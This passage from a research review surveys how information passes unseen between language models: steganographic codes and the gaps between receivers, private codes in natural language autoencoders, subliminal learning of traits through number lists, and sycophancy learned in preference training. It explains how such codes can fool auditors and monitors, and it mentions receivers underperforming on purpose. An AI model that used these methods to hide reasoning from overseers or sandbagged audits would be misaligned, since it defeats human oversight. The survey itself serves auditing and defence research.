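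Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a model to track a series of coin flips in writing. One version wrote normally, one used two codewords and one used four. Each model acted as its own receiver. Reading the four-codeword model's reasoning improved that model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points and the normal model's by only about 4, for a normalised gap of 0.92. When the two-codeword model was the outside reader, it gained 37 points and the gap fell to 0.29. When the normal model read the two-codeword model's reasoning, the gap was 0.70, although that reader also lacked exactly two codewords. Knowing part of a code evidently made the rest much easier to work out. When both readers were the same model, the gap was close to zero.

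Another of their experiments comes closer to erasure. They rewarded a model for summarising loan applications in a negative tone if the applicant was English and a positive tone if Welsh, and penalised any explicit mention of nationality. In the data, lenders had rejected every English applicant and accepted every Welsh one. Given the summary and the application with the nationality deleted, both the trained model and an untrained one predicted the decision correctly about 88% of the time. The summary did not help either model predict the applicant's nationality, with accuracies of 44% and 46%.

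If told how the lenders decided, a reader could have turned the predicted decision into an equally good guess about nationality. The summaries therefore carried information about nationality, but the readers lacked the rule connecting tone to nationality. An auditor who had asked only about nationality would have wrongly concluded that this information was gone.

The normalised gap for the loan decision was $-1$, which means that the untrained model gained twice as much from the summary as the trained one (22 points against 11). The untrained model was less accurate without the summary, but both models reached the same accuracy with it. A gap can therefore reflect differences in how well the readers do without the message as well as in what they can decode from it.

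### Limits of the steganographic gap

Choosing a good outside reader is difficult. If it is generally weaker than the receiver, the auditor may mistake its failures for evidence of a code. If it is closely related to the receiver, it may share part of the code. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher, and outside readers based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. They suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help with decoding, though they also mention that stricter safeguards in the newer models could explain the difference. Letting the outside reader reason for longer also narrowed the gap in the coin experiment.

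The result also depends on the question. In one test, a cipher scrambled the words of a solution but not its numbers. The gap was near zero for predicting the answer but large for detecting a remark that the model knew it was being tested. A receiver could also underperform on purpose, or use the information only after the audit ends.

The gap between the receiver and the outside reader can't show that erasure worked, because it measures how exclusive the information is, not whether it is present. If both can tell a candidate's gender from the summary, the gap is zero even though the erasure has failed. A test of erasure should instead report the receiver's gain over its own no-message baseline.

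### Scoring the writer and the reader separately

When a reader guesses wrong, either the text lacked the information or the reader failed to extract it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, separated these two explanations for deliberate steganography. They asked three models to hide short messages in ordinary replies, producing 7,200 texts. For each text, a program that knew the intended message checked whether any of a fixed set of procedures could reconstruct that message, and a language model independently tried to decode it.

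In 168 cases the program could reconstruct a message that the model could not. In the clearest comparison, all three models read the same 158 texts. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. Gemini had written 153 of these texts itself, so its advantage may come partly from recognizing its own writing habits and partly from greater skill. When the messages were more explicit in the text, all three models recovered nearly all of them.

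On another set of 72 texts, instructions for extracting the hidden symbols raised Claude's successes from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. The texts were the same with and without the instructions, so the added successes came entirely from side information.

A correct answer can also mislead. Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in each of 58 texts and asked Gemini to decode them. Gemini returned the new message four times and the original 44 times, although the texts no longer contained the original. It may have corrected what looked like a spelling mistake, as a human reader would. When the researchers replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

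The checking program also missed some messages. After the team added procedures for patterns they had noticed in the texts, the share of Gemini's texts with a verified message rose from 42.8% to 71.0%, and Gemini moved from last place to first. Even then, 946 successful decodings remained unexplained. A text may therefore contain a message even if the program finds none. Similarly, if a receiver guesses gender less well after the erasure, the text may contain less information about gender, or the erasure may have changed the wording in a way that this receiver has not learned to read. Training a new receiver on texts from the edited sender would help distinguish between these explanations.

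### Models that put activations into words

In a natural language autoencoder, the receiver's only task is to rebuild the sender's internal state from text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Each autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of a target model. The verbalizer receives one activation $h$ from the target, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which is cut off at the layer $h$ came from, reads only this text and produces an estimate $\hat h$.

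The two models train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a better reconstruction. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0.

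Before this joint training, both models learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The pair explains 30–40% of the variance after this supervised stage and 60–80% by the end of training. A few hundred words can therefore carry most of the variation in a vector with thousands of entries, provided the reading model starts with the same weights as the writing model and trains alongside it.

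The score does not show whether a particular concept survived. For a balanced two-valued concept, the difference $\delta$ between the group averages contributes $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/4$ to the variance. If that is 1% of the total, a reconstruction could lose the concept completely and still explain 99% of the variance, while one that explains 60% might preserve it. The explanations give more direct evidence that some concepts survive, because they mention traits of the user that the context implies, including gender and occupation.

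The words can also carry content back into the target model. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, which the model went on to use as its rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, and the model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction did not change the rhyme in this model, although it did in Claude Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder trained at another layer.

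A concept that a model keeps out of its text can still be in its activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without writing it. Verbalizers trained on the original models named the word at 14–27% of positions. The fine-tuning had taught the models to withhold the word, not to erase it, so the verbalizers were reading information that an eraser would be meant to remove.

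### Private codes between trained partners

The training objective does not require the explanations to be readable. In some of Anthropic's early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The final autoencoders showed little sign of this. Paraphrasing their explanations, shuffling the paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still expect enough further training to produce a hidden code.

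A high score cannot rule one out. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved this with a short argument. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any reversible rewriting of texts, such as one that swaps "man" and "woman" throughout. Suppose that the verbalizer applies $\sigma$ to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it before reading. Then

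$$R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(V(h)))\big)=R(V(h)).$$

Every reconstruction and every score based on it stays the same, but anyone who takes the words at face value is misled. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an autoencoder that started from deliberately implausible explanations later explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one. Judges found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the normal one's.

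A reader that did not train with the writer can expose a private code that the writer developed with its original reader. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) used small models and artificial stories in which every fact was known, changing one claim at a time and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. In all five runs of standard training, the writer and reader developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. In the parts of the text with such codes, the reconstruction depended on 53–89% of claims with the original reader but only 8–23% with an independent one. It still depended on true claims after the swap, so the independent reader was not simply worse. One code even used a fact that the model had not yet read when the activation was taken, so the pair was passing information through a slot in the sentence that was otherwise meaningless.

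For a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, the score survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the reconstruction relied on the gist of the text. It detectably depended on only about 2% of the specific claims, but this is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. Denamganaï found that Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's own at matching the Qwen autoencoder's explanations to accurate descriptions. Gemma's reconstructor did have an advantage on Gemma's explanations when the descriptions kept their original wording, which suggests some private conventions. Joint training therefore does produce codes, but their effect is small in these released models.

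Much of what an activation contains doesn't reach the text. Denamganaï gave a language model judge an explanation and asked it to pick a true description of the conversation from a set that included versions with one or two false details. With the explanation, the judge closed only 12% of the gap between guessing without relevant evidence and perfect performance for Qwen, and about 25% for Gemma. With the conversation itself, it closed 92–100%. In another test, a hint in the prompt had sometimes caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of this information.

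### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have erased a concept from a model's hidden states, let the model write, and measured how well a second model can guess the concept from the text. The scrubbing experiment in *LEACE* shows that erasure changes word prediction, but nobody tried to read the concept from the resulting text. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) comes close. It uses text sampled from language models and measures how much information about a concept remains in the model after removing a linear subspace, but it does not test whether a separate reader can guess the concept.

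An experimenter could run such a test with a natural language autoencoder. They would erase gender from an activation, have the verbalizer describe the edited activation, and check whether gender reappears in the reconstructor's output. Since the reconstructor could guess gender from a profession such as midwife, the test should use pairs of CVs that differ only in gender.

The experimenter would sample many explanations for each CV in a pair and compare the two sets of reconstructions. Any consistent difference would have to come from the words, because the reconstructor receives nothing else. Repeating the comparison with an independently trained reconstructor would show whether the difference is expressed in plain language or in a code that only the original reconstructor can decode.

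## Training a receiver on the sender's output

A receiver can also train on the sender's text. Training changes the receiver's weights and lets it learn from patterns that are too weak to detect in any one passage but add up across many.

Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Their teacher was a language model told to love owls in its system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The teacher continued short lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded any answer that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the prompt, on the remaining lists. After training, the student named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also occurred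 when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the teacher got its preference from fine-tuning instead of a prompt.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with cats and 100,000 number lists per teacher. When asked which animal they loved, the student models named a cat in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model.

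Cloud's team also looked for the trait in the lists themselves. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), the team had other language models judge the data and also placed examples in a model's prompt, but neither method identified the trait. When the team shuffled the numbers across all the answers, transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. Transfer failed between models that started from different random weights, according to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026).

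This differs from erasure because the researchers filtered only the text, and the teacher's hidden states kept the preference. Training also changed the student's weights, whereas a later layer or a frozen second model has to use the weights it already has. The experiment measured whether the student acquired the teacher's preference for owls, and a student that did may still be unable to report what the teacher preferred. The setup also differs from steganography because nobody designed a code.

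### Why a shared start helps

Cloud and colleagues gave a short argument for why the student should move towards the teacher. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher have moved to $\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. Write $f(\theta)$ for a model's outputs on the training prompts and $J$ for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs are then approximately

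$$f(\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta)\approx f(\theta_0)+\varepsilon J\Delta.$$

The student lowers the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, $\tfrac12\lVert f(\theta)-f(\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta)\rVert^2$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ from $\theta_0$ changes its weights by

$$\delta=\eta\varepsilon\,J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

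The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's change had no first-order effect on the outputs.

If the teacher was trained by one gradient step on some loss $L$, such as the loss for predicting that it loves owls, then $\Delta=-\nabla L(\theta_0)$. The student's step changes that loss by about $\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot\delta=-\eta\varepsilon\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2$. The student therefore lowers its loss on the teacher's task by imitating the teacher's numbers, even though the numbers contain no reference to that task.

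A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why a shared starting point matters. Let $a$ be the model's preference for owls and $a+2b$ its output on number prompts. Raising the teacher's $a$ by 1 raises this output by 1. A student with the same structure imitates the increase by moving its weights along $(1,2)$, which raises its own $a$. If the student were a different network whose number output was $-a+2b$, imitating the same increase would move its weights along $(-1,2)$ and lower its preference for owls. Without a shared start, as when engineers distil an unlearned model into a randomly initialised one, the argument gives no guarantee in either direction.

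In the main experiment, however, the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, derived a version for a teacher whose weights do not change. They create the trait by adding a fixed vector $\Delta$ to the teacher's hidden states, and the student learns a vector of its own. Since a language model's outputs are probabilities, the first step is along

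$$F\Delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\big[J^{\mathsf T}\Lambda J\big],$$

where $J$ now holds the derivatives of the word scores with respect to the added vector, and $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the next-token choice. The inner product $\Delta\cdot F\Delta$ again cannot be negative. This covers prompted teachers to the extent that a prompt acts like an added vector.

### From one step to a full training run

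*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets the theorem as applying near the shared starting point. $J$ changes as the student trains, so later steps are not guaranteed to move the student towards the teacher. A teacher that has moved further from the starting point gives a stronger signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of the teacher's change.

Cloud and colleagues had a small test case in which other researchers could follow the later steps. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. This training ignores some extra outputs of the network, and the student learns only to match those outputs on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, used three extra outputs and 100 random starts. Their students classified digits with an average accuracy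 of 55.3%, compared with about 10% for guessing, although they had seen no digits in training.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for matching the extra outputs with the gradient that would improve digit recognition. The two gradients pointed in partly the same direction on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075, so they were nearly perpendicular. This slight alignment still caused the transfer. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component at the steps where it was positive, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. Computing the component requires labelled digits, so a defender could use this method only against a trait they already suspected.

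The number of extra outputs also limits what the student can learn. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the signal covers at most as many dimensions of the last hidden layer as there are extra outputs. Noise images work better than structured ones, and their analysis suggests this is because noise activates more of the directions that the digit task uses.

The inner product says little about how closely the student's step matches the teacher's change. Multiplying by $F$ amplifies the directions that strongly affect the numbers and shrinks the others. Chen, Ding and colleagues accordingly found that the first gradient aligned poorly with $\Delta$. Repeated steps correct this. If $\lambda$ measures how strongly a direction affects the output, the share of the teacher's component recovered after $k$ steps is about

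$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k.$$

With $\eta=1$, the student fully recovers a direction with $\lambda=1$ in one step. It recovers 1% of a direction with $\lambda=0.01$ after one step and 63% after 100 steps. In an experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, a student trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities for only 500 number lists recovered 99% of the teacher's vector in the strongest group of directions and 77% in the weakest.

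Students usually train only on tokens sampled from the teacher. Sampling adds noise, and the repeated steps that recover weak directions also amplify it. By the paper's formulas, the noise in a fully recovered direction has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{\lambda N}$ after $N$ independent tokens. For $\lambda=0.01$, that is 1 after 100 tokens, as large as a teacher component of size 1, and 0.1 after 10,000. Even with tens of thousands of lists, students trained on sampled tokens recovered the vector less well than the student trained on full probabilities. New answers to the same prompts helped as much as new prompts, so the large datasets help mainly by averaging out noise. The same averaging lets a reader detect a small bias in word choice, but here it happens through gradient descent and the texts need no labels.

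### Transfer between different models

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues showed that transfer does not require the sender and receiver to have the same initial weights. The one-step argument shows that sharing them helps, and Cloud's failed transfers between models had suggested that it was necessary. Tang and colleagues used small models with known training histories: Pythia models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and OLMo models with about a billion. Some had the same initial weights but were trained on their data in a different order, and others had different initial weights but the same data order. The released models that were supposed to have different initial weights actually had the same ones, so the team retrained two of them.

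For each pair, they fine-tuned a teacher to prefer an animal, trained students on the teacher's filtered numbers, and trained control students on numbers from the unmodified model. They then counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did. The table shows gains in percentage points over the matched control, only for the students that passed this test.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
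|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: different initial weights and training texts | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
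| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row is far above chance. For Pythia models that differ in both respects, shuffling the treated and control labels would rarely put more than about 2% of students above every control. But the typical effect is small. The medians alone also understate the advantage of using the same model, because far more same-model students passed the test. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. All the models had the same or similar tokenizers, so they split numbers in similar ways.

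These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a push in the right direction for only one kind of pair. In the two-weight example, a different network's number output could be $a+b$, and imitation would then increase that network's preference for owls too. Different models may share some accidental links between numbers and animals, perhaps because they were trained on similar text, but the study does not establish where such links come from.

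Tang and colleagues found that much of the signal in Pythia lies in how often the teacher uses each number. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers, then took answers from the unmodified model and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts. Each new number was independent of the prompt and of its neighbours, so the lists contained no information about the teacher beyond these frequencies. Across four traits and three Pythia models, the lists produced 40–92% of the original transfer. In four OLMo models they produced only 5–36%, which is closer to the shuffling result in GPT-4.1 nano. A filter that destroys the order of a sender's output may therefore remove most of a trait for one model and very little for another.

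Swapping the teacher and student could also change the result considerably. In one Pythia model, the checkpoint from training step 85,000 was a better teacher than student. Across saved checkpoints, the product of a teacher score and a student score, corrected for how close together the checkpoints were, explained about 95–98% of the variation in transfer. If one student learns nothing from a teacher's output, that student may be a poor learner, and another could still learn the trait.

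Transfer was more consistent, and took less training, when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities. The animal preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30, a teacher built from a different base model transmitted more of it than one built from the student's own. These probabilities can include the animal's name even where the training text does not, so filtering the text is of little use if the receiver also sees them. When the loss used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left out 43 animal names, transfer dropped sharply, and almost none remained from Pythia 160M to 410M.

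### Which numbers carry the signal

Schrodi and colleagues had earlier located the signal in "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different preferences would pick different next tokens. Training only on these positions preserved the transfer, and ignoring them weakened it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found a similar concentration when it measured how much more likely each token was under a biased prompt than under neutral ones. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67% of a sequence's total when the teacher loved owls and 71% when it was prompted to give malicious answers.

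A defender could in principle delete those tokens. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that deleting them was the most effective filter for most animals and models. But finding the tokens requires teachers with other preferences to compare against, and a defender who doesn't know what trait to look for would not have such teachers. Methods that estimate each example's influence on the student sometimes recovered much of the difference by removing 10% of the examples.

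In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers instead of a teacher's output. They excluded from the loss the numbers they estimated would push the model away from a target animal. This changed which animal the models named as their favourite. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed or data order. This fits the weak transfer between Pythia models with separate histories.

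### Steering vectors and random networks

Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but they don't explain how a few unusual numbers make a student like cats. Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. They computed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ by averaging the teacher's hidden states under the trait prompt and subtracting their average under a neutral prompt. Training on the numbers moved the student's hidden states in a direction closely aligned with $v_{\text{teacher}}$. When they reset the student's states along that direction to the original model's values, over half of the acquired preference disappeared.

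A student is also more likely to learn a preference that $v_{\text{teacher}}$ can induce strongly. Across 16 animals, the correlation in Qwen2.5 7B was 0.75. Students did not learn the preference for any of the four animals where adding the vector had no effect. Tang and colleagues found a similar association in Pythia, but could not detect it after accounting for how strongly each teacher preferred its animal.

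Adding a vector that gives a model a preference for an animal also slightly changes unrelated outputs, such as which numbers the model generates. A student built on the same model learns the vector, and with it the preference, by copying these side effects. Another model represents the animal differently, so its vector has different side effects. Blank and colleagues tested this by adding each model's vector and checking whether the model then predicted a biased teacher's numbers better. Qwen's and OLMo's vectors reliably improved predictions of numbers from their own model, while OLMo's vectors worsened predictions of Qwen's numbers.

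Hadley and Gultepe describe the teacher as close to a random network when it writes numbers. In their account, a prompt about owls changes its number choices through accidental connections, and only a student with the same connections can link those changes back to owls. If so, more accidental connections should increase transfer. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. If meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives, had carried the signal, noise should have weakened it. However, noise could also make a model's number choices more sensitive to its prompt in general, so the result does not show that accidental connections are the only route.

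But the mapping from trait to numbers can't be entirely random. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how each teacher's data changed a student's preference for 30 related traits, such as colours or cities. A teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75% of 900 cases, another trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56% that trait came from the same group, such as the same family of hues. Teachers with similar effects on number frequencies also tended to have similar effects on students. Similar prompts may therefore shift number choices in similar ways, even if those choices have no meaning in themselves. If so, a receiver may recover a rough version of the trait more easily than the exact one.

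Hadley and Gultepe's results only partly support the steering-vector account. They found a clear copy of the vector in students whose teachers had been steered with one, but not in students of prompted teachers, even though those students also acquired the preference. They looked for a vector taken from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues had looked for the shift caused by the teacher's own prompt, and the two groups used different models. Still, when Hadley and Gultepe trained only a steering vector on a prompted teacher's numbers, the model did not acquire the preference, so one vector may not capture everything a prompt does.

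The training method also matters. Most of these studies used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Blank and colleagues saw the effect only with LoRA and with optimizers that scale the step separately for each weight. Tang and colleagues then produced it in Pythia 160M by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, at a much higher learning rate. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the preference weakens or disappears if the system prompt used in testing differs from the one used in training, so a student that shows no sign of the trait under one prompt could show it under another.

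### Erasing the trait inside the teacher

In a test close to concept erasure, Blank and colleagues left the trait prompt in place but removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's hidden states while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost none of the preference. So a linear edit to the sender's state largely stopped a receiver with the same weights from learning a trait through training. The edit removed the average shift caused by the prompt, which is what these students seem to copy.

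The experiment measured the students' preferences, and the numbers may still have contained information that the students did not learn. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that this can happen with unedited teachers. Suppose a model with prompt $s^*$ generated the numbers. If the same model tries to predict them with another prompt $s$, its expected loss is

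$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p_{s^*})\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(p_{s^*}\,\Vert\,p_s)\big],$$

where $p_s$ is its distribution over answers to the number prompt $x$, $H$ is uncertainty and $D$ is relative entropy. The first term does not depend on $s$, and the second is smallest, at zero, when $s=s^*$. With unlimited unfiltered data, and under mild conditions on the model, no other prompt fits as well. The numbers then identify the teacher's prompt exactly to anyone who has the model and enough computing power.

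Searching all possible prompts is impractical, so Hu and colleagues developed an approximation called SALVE. It first finds 128 vectors that, used in place of a written system prompt, make the numbers as predictable as possible. It then has the model put these vectors into words, building the written prompt sentence by sentence and keeping the versions that best predict the numbers. On data from Qwen2.5 7B, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. Seven search methods that did not have the model put such vectors into words never produced a prompt that named it.

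SALVE also identified the trait in datasets that students had trained on without acquiring it. In some of these cases, training the student differently, for example by updating only the vectors that represent its vocabulary, brought out the preference. A student's failure to learn a trait is therefore weak evidence that the trait is absent from the data. Running SALVE on numbers from the edited teacher would be a stronger test of the erasure.

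The result is also relevant to whether shared weights can act as a key. Cloud's team could not find the trait by showing the numbers to language models, while SALVE found it with the help of the model that wrote them. But SALVE had 10,000 answers and many rounds of optimisation, so its success may be due to computation as much as to the weights. A fair comparison would require running the same search with another model.

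### From numbers to pictures

The trait that a student picks up from numbers can also affect how it represents images. Amjith and colleagues trained the language part of Qwen3-VL, which reads both text and images, on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, colour, pattern, art style or everyday object. They left the image encoder unchanged. They showed the students 160 pictures unrelated to the trait, and in 53 of 56 students, the representations of these pictures moved towards those of the trait. For animals and colours, the average shift was 5.4% of the distance between pictures of the trait and pictures of comparable things.

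The image generator Qwen-Image uses the same model to process its prompts, so the team could replace that model with a student. Given the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the generator then drew cats 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original model. Colours and art styles showed almost no increase, although the students' representations had also shifted towards them. The generator takes a colour from one word of the prompt, such as "dress", and a small shift spread over every word is not enough to change it. A receiver can contain information that the next part of the system does not use, as with concepts inside one network.

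The students mostly acquired the subject but not the teacher's attitude to it. When a teacher was prompted to hate cats, its students still named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as the students of a cat-loving teacher. The attitude did transfer for the colour crimson, which students of the loving teacher named as their favourite 65% of the time and students of the hating teacher 3%. An auditor who asks only about a student's preferences could miss a concept that the student acquired without the teacher's attitude to it.

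Amjith and colleagues also found the trait in nearly every student by translating the change in its weights into words. This test needs the original model for comparison, but not the teacher or the training data.

### Sycophancy that filtering did not remove

Fel and colleagues studied a trait that nobody had planted. OLMo 3, an open language model, becomes much more sycophantic during a training stage that uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the chosen one over the rejected one. They measured sycophancy by asking the model factual multiple-choice questions, telling it that its answer was wrong, and counting how often it changed its answer.

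Most of the chosen answers came from a large Qwen3 model and most of the rejected ones from a small one. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and the suspected cause is that OLMo learned this difference. But a language model judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the data, and more often in the rejected answers than in the chosen ones. Unlike in Cloud's experiment, the teachers and the student came from different model families, and the data were ordinary text, which can carry far more information than numbers can, including signs that the judge did not recognise.

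Filtering out 30,000 pairs that activated a sycophancy probe reduced sycophancy only slightly. Adjusting the reward for individual examples did not solve the problem either, and neither did inoculation prompting, which requests the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to learn it. These methods reduced sycophancy only by also making the model learn less of what the stage was meant to teach, much as a lower learning rate would.

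The successful method left the data alone and changed what the student could rely on. Let $z$ be the student's hidden state, $v$ a direction for sycophancy, and $s(z)$ the margin by which the student prefers the chosen answer. The training loss gets the penalty from the Waterbirds experiment that multiplies the response to a direction by how much of that direction is present:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\nabla s(z)\cdot v)\,(z\cdot v)\big)^2\Big].$$

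With this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 stayed about as sycophantic as it was before this training stage and kept nearly all of the training's benefit. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Related penalties that shuffled the sycophancy component between examples or added noise to it did not work. Fel and colleagues suggest that the successful penalty changes the direction of the weight updates, so it doesn't depend on finding sycophancy in individual examples. Adding the sycophancy vector to the hidden states during training, which also changes the updates, worked moderately well.

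After the penalty, the student still represented sycophancy but relied on it less when choosing between answers. The original probe's AUROC for detecting it fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a newly trained linear probe detected it perfectly. The engineers had to know which trait to look for, but they could compute its direction from the student as it was before this stage, without access to either Qwen model.

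## Redaction and what the receiver already knows

An editor redacts a text by deleting or masking passages before someone else reads it, but the receiver can fill the gaps from its own knowledge. Suppose the editor masks Margaret Thatcher's name in a biography but leaves in that she was born in Grantham in 1925 and was British prime minister from 1979 to 1990. Anyone who knows some British history can supply the name from those details.

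As a simplified example, suppose the receiver has information about 4,096 politicians and assigns each the same probability of being the subject of the biography. Its uncertainty about the name is then 12 bits. Suppose also that 64 of the politicians held the office, 4 of those 64 were born in the right town, and 1 of those 4 served in the right years. The office, birthplace and dates then contribute 6, 4 and 2 bits, respectively. If the editor also masks the dates, the receiver's chance of naming the right person falls from certainty to 1 in 4. Masking the birthplace as well lowers it to 1 in 64.

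By the chain rule, the receiver's information about the name is what it had beforehand plus what the message adds. Here it starts with none, since a knowledge of history doesn't reveal whose biography it will receive, and the redacted text adds all 12 bits. If the receiver had asked for Thatcher's biography, it would have had all 12 bits in advance and the text would have added nothing. The receiver gives the correct name in both cases, but the redacted text reveals it only in the first.

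### Answers that come from the receiver

Tests of verbalizers, which answer questions about another model's hidden states, have the same ambiguity. In tests by Li and colleagues, Llama 3 averaged 64% when given only the sender's input text, the same as a trained verbalizer given the hidden states. Patchscopes averaged 38%, even though it produced one answer per layer and any correct answer counted.

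Li and colleagues then made the two models' knowledge differ. They invented people, each with six attributes, including country of origin and favourite food, and trained the sender on biographies and interviews about them. The verbalizer received only the sender's hidden states and a question. When the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by a person's name, the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a sender on the result, the verbalizer was right only 3% of the time. The sender had learned the shuffled facts, but the verbalizer's answers agreed more often with the original, stereotypical ones.

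In a third version, both the names and the attributes were invented, so neither model could have been trained on them before. The table shows the average accuracy over the six attributes, grouped by which model had learned the facts.

| Sender learned the facts | Verbalizer learned the facts | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 24% | 35% |
| No | Yes | 27% | 37% |

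The verbalizer did about as well when the sender knew nothing about these people as when both models had learned the facts. The comparison with the first row is rough because the second row's test allowed at most ten answers per attribute, and a random guess among ten is right 10% of the time. But an engineer who saw only the second row could easily have concluded that the verbalizer was reading the sender's knowledge.

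Some verbalizers do recover facts they never learned. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained verbalizers on a wider mix of tasks and tested them on its own version of the shuffled data. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5% without this training to about 14%, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Since shuffling had made the stereotypes useless, the improvement probably came from the hidden states. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) still finds such verbalizers hard to evaluate, because they can answer many questions by recovering the sender's input text.

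### Restoring masked passages

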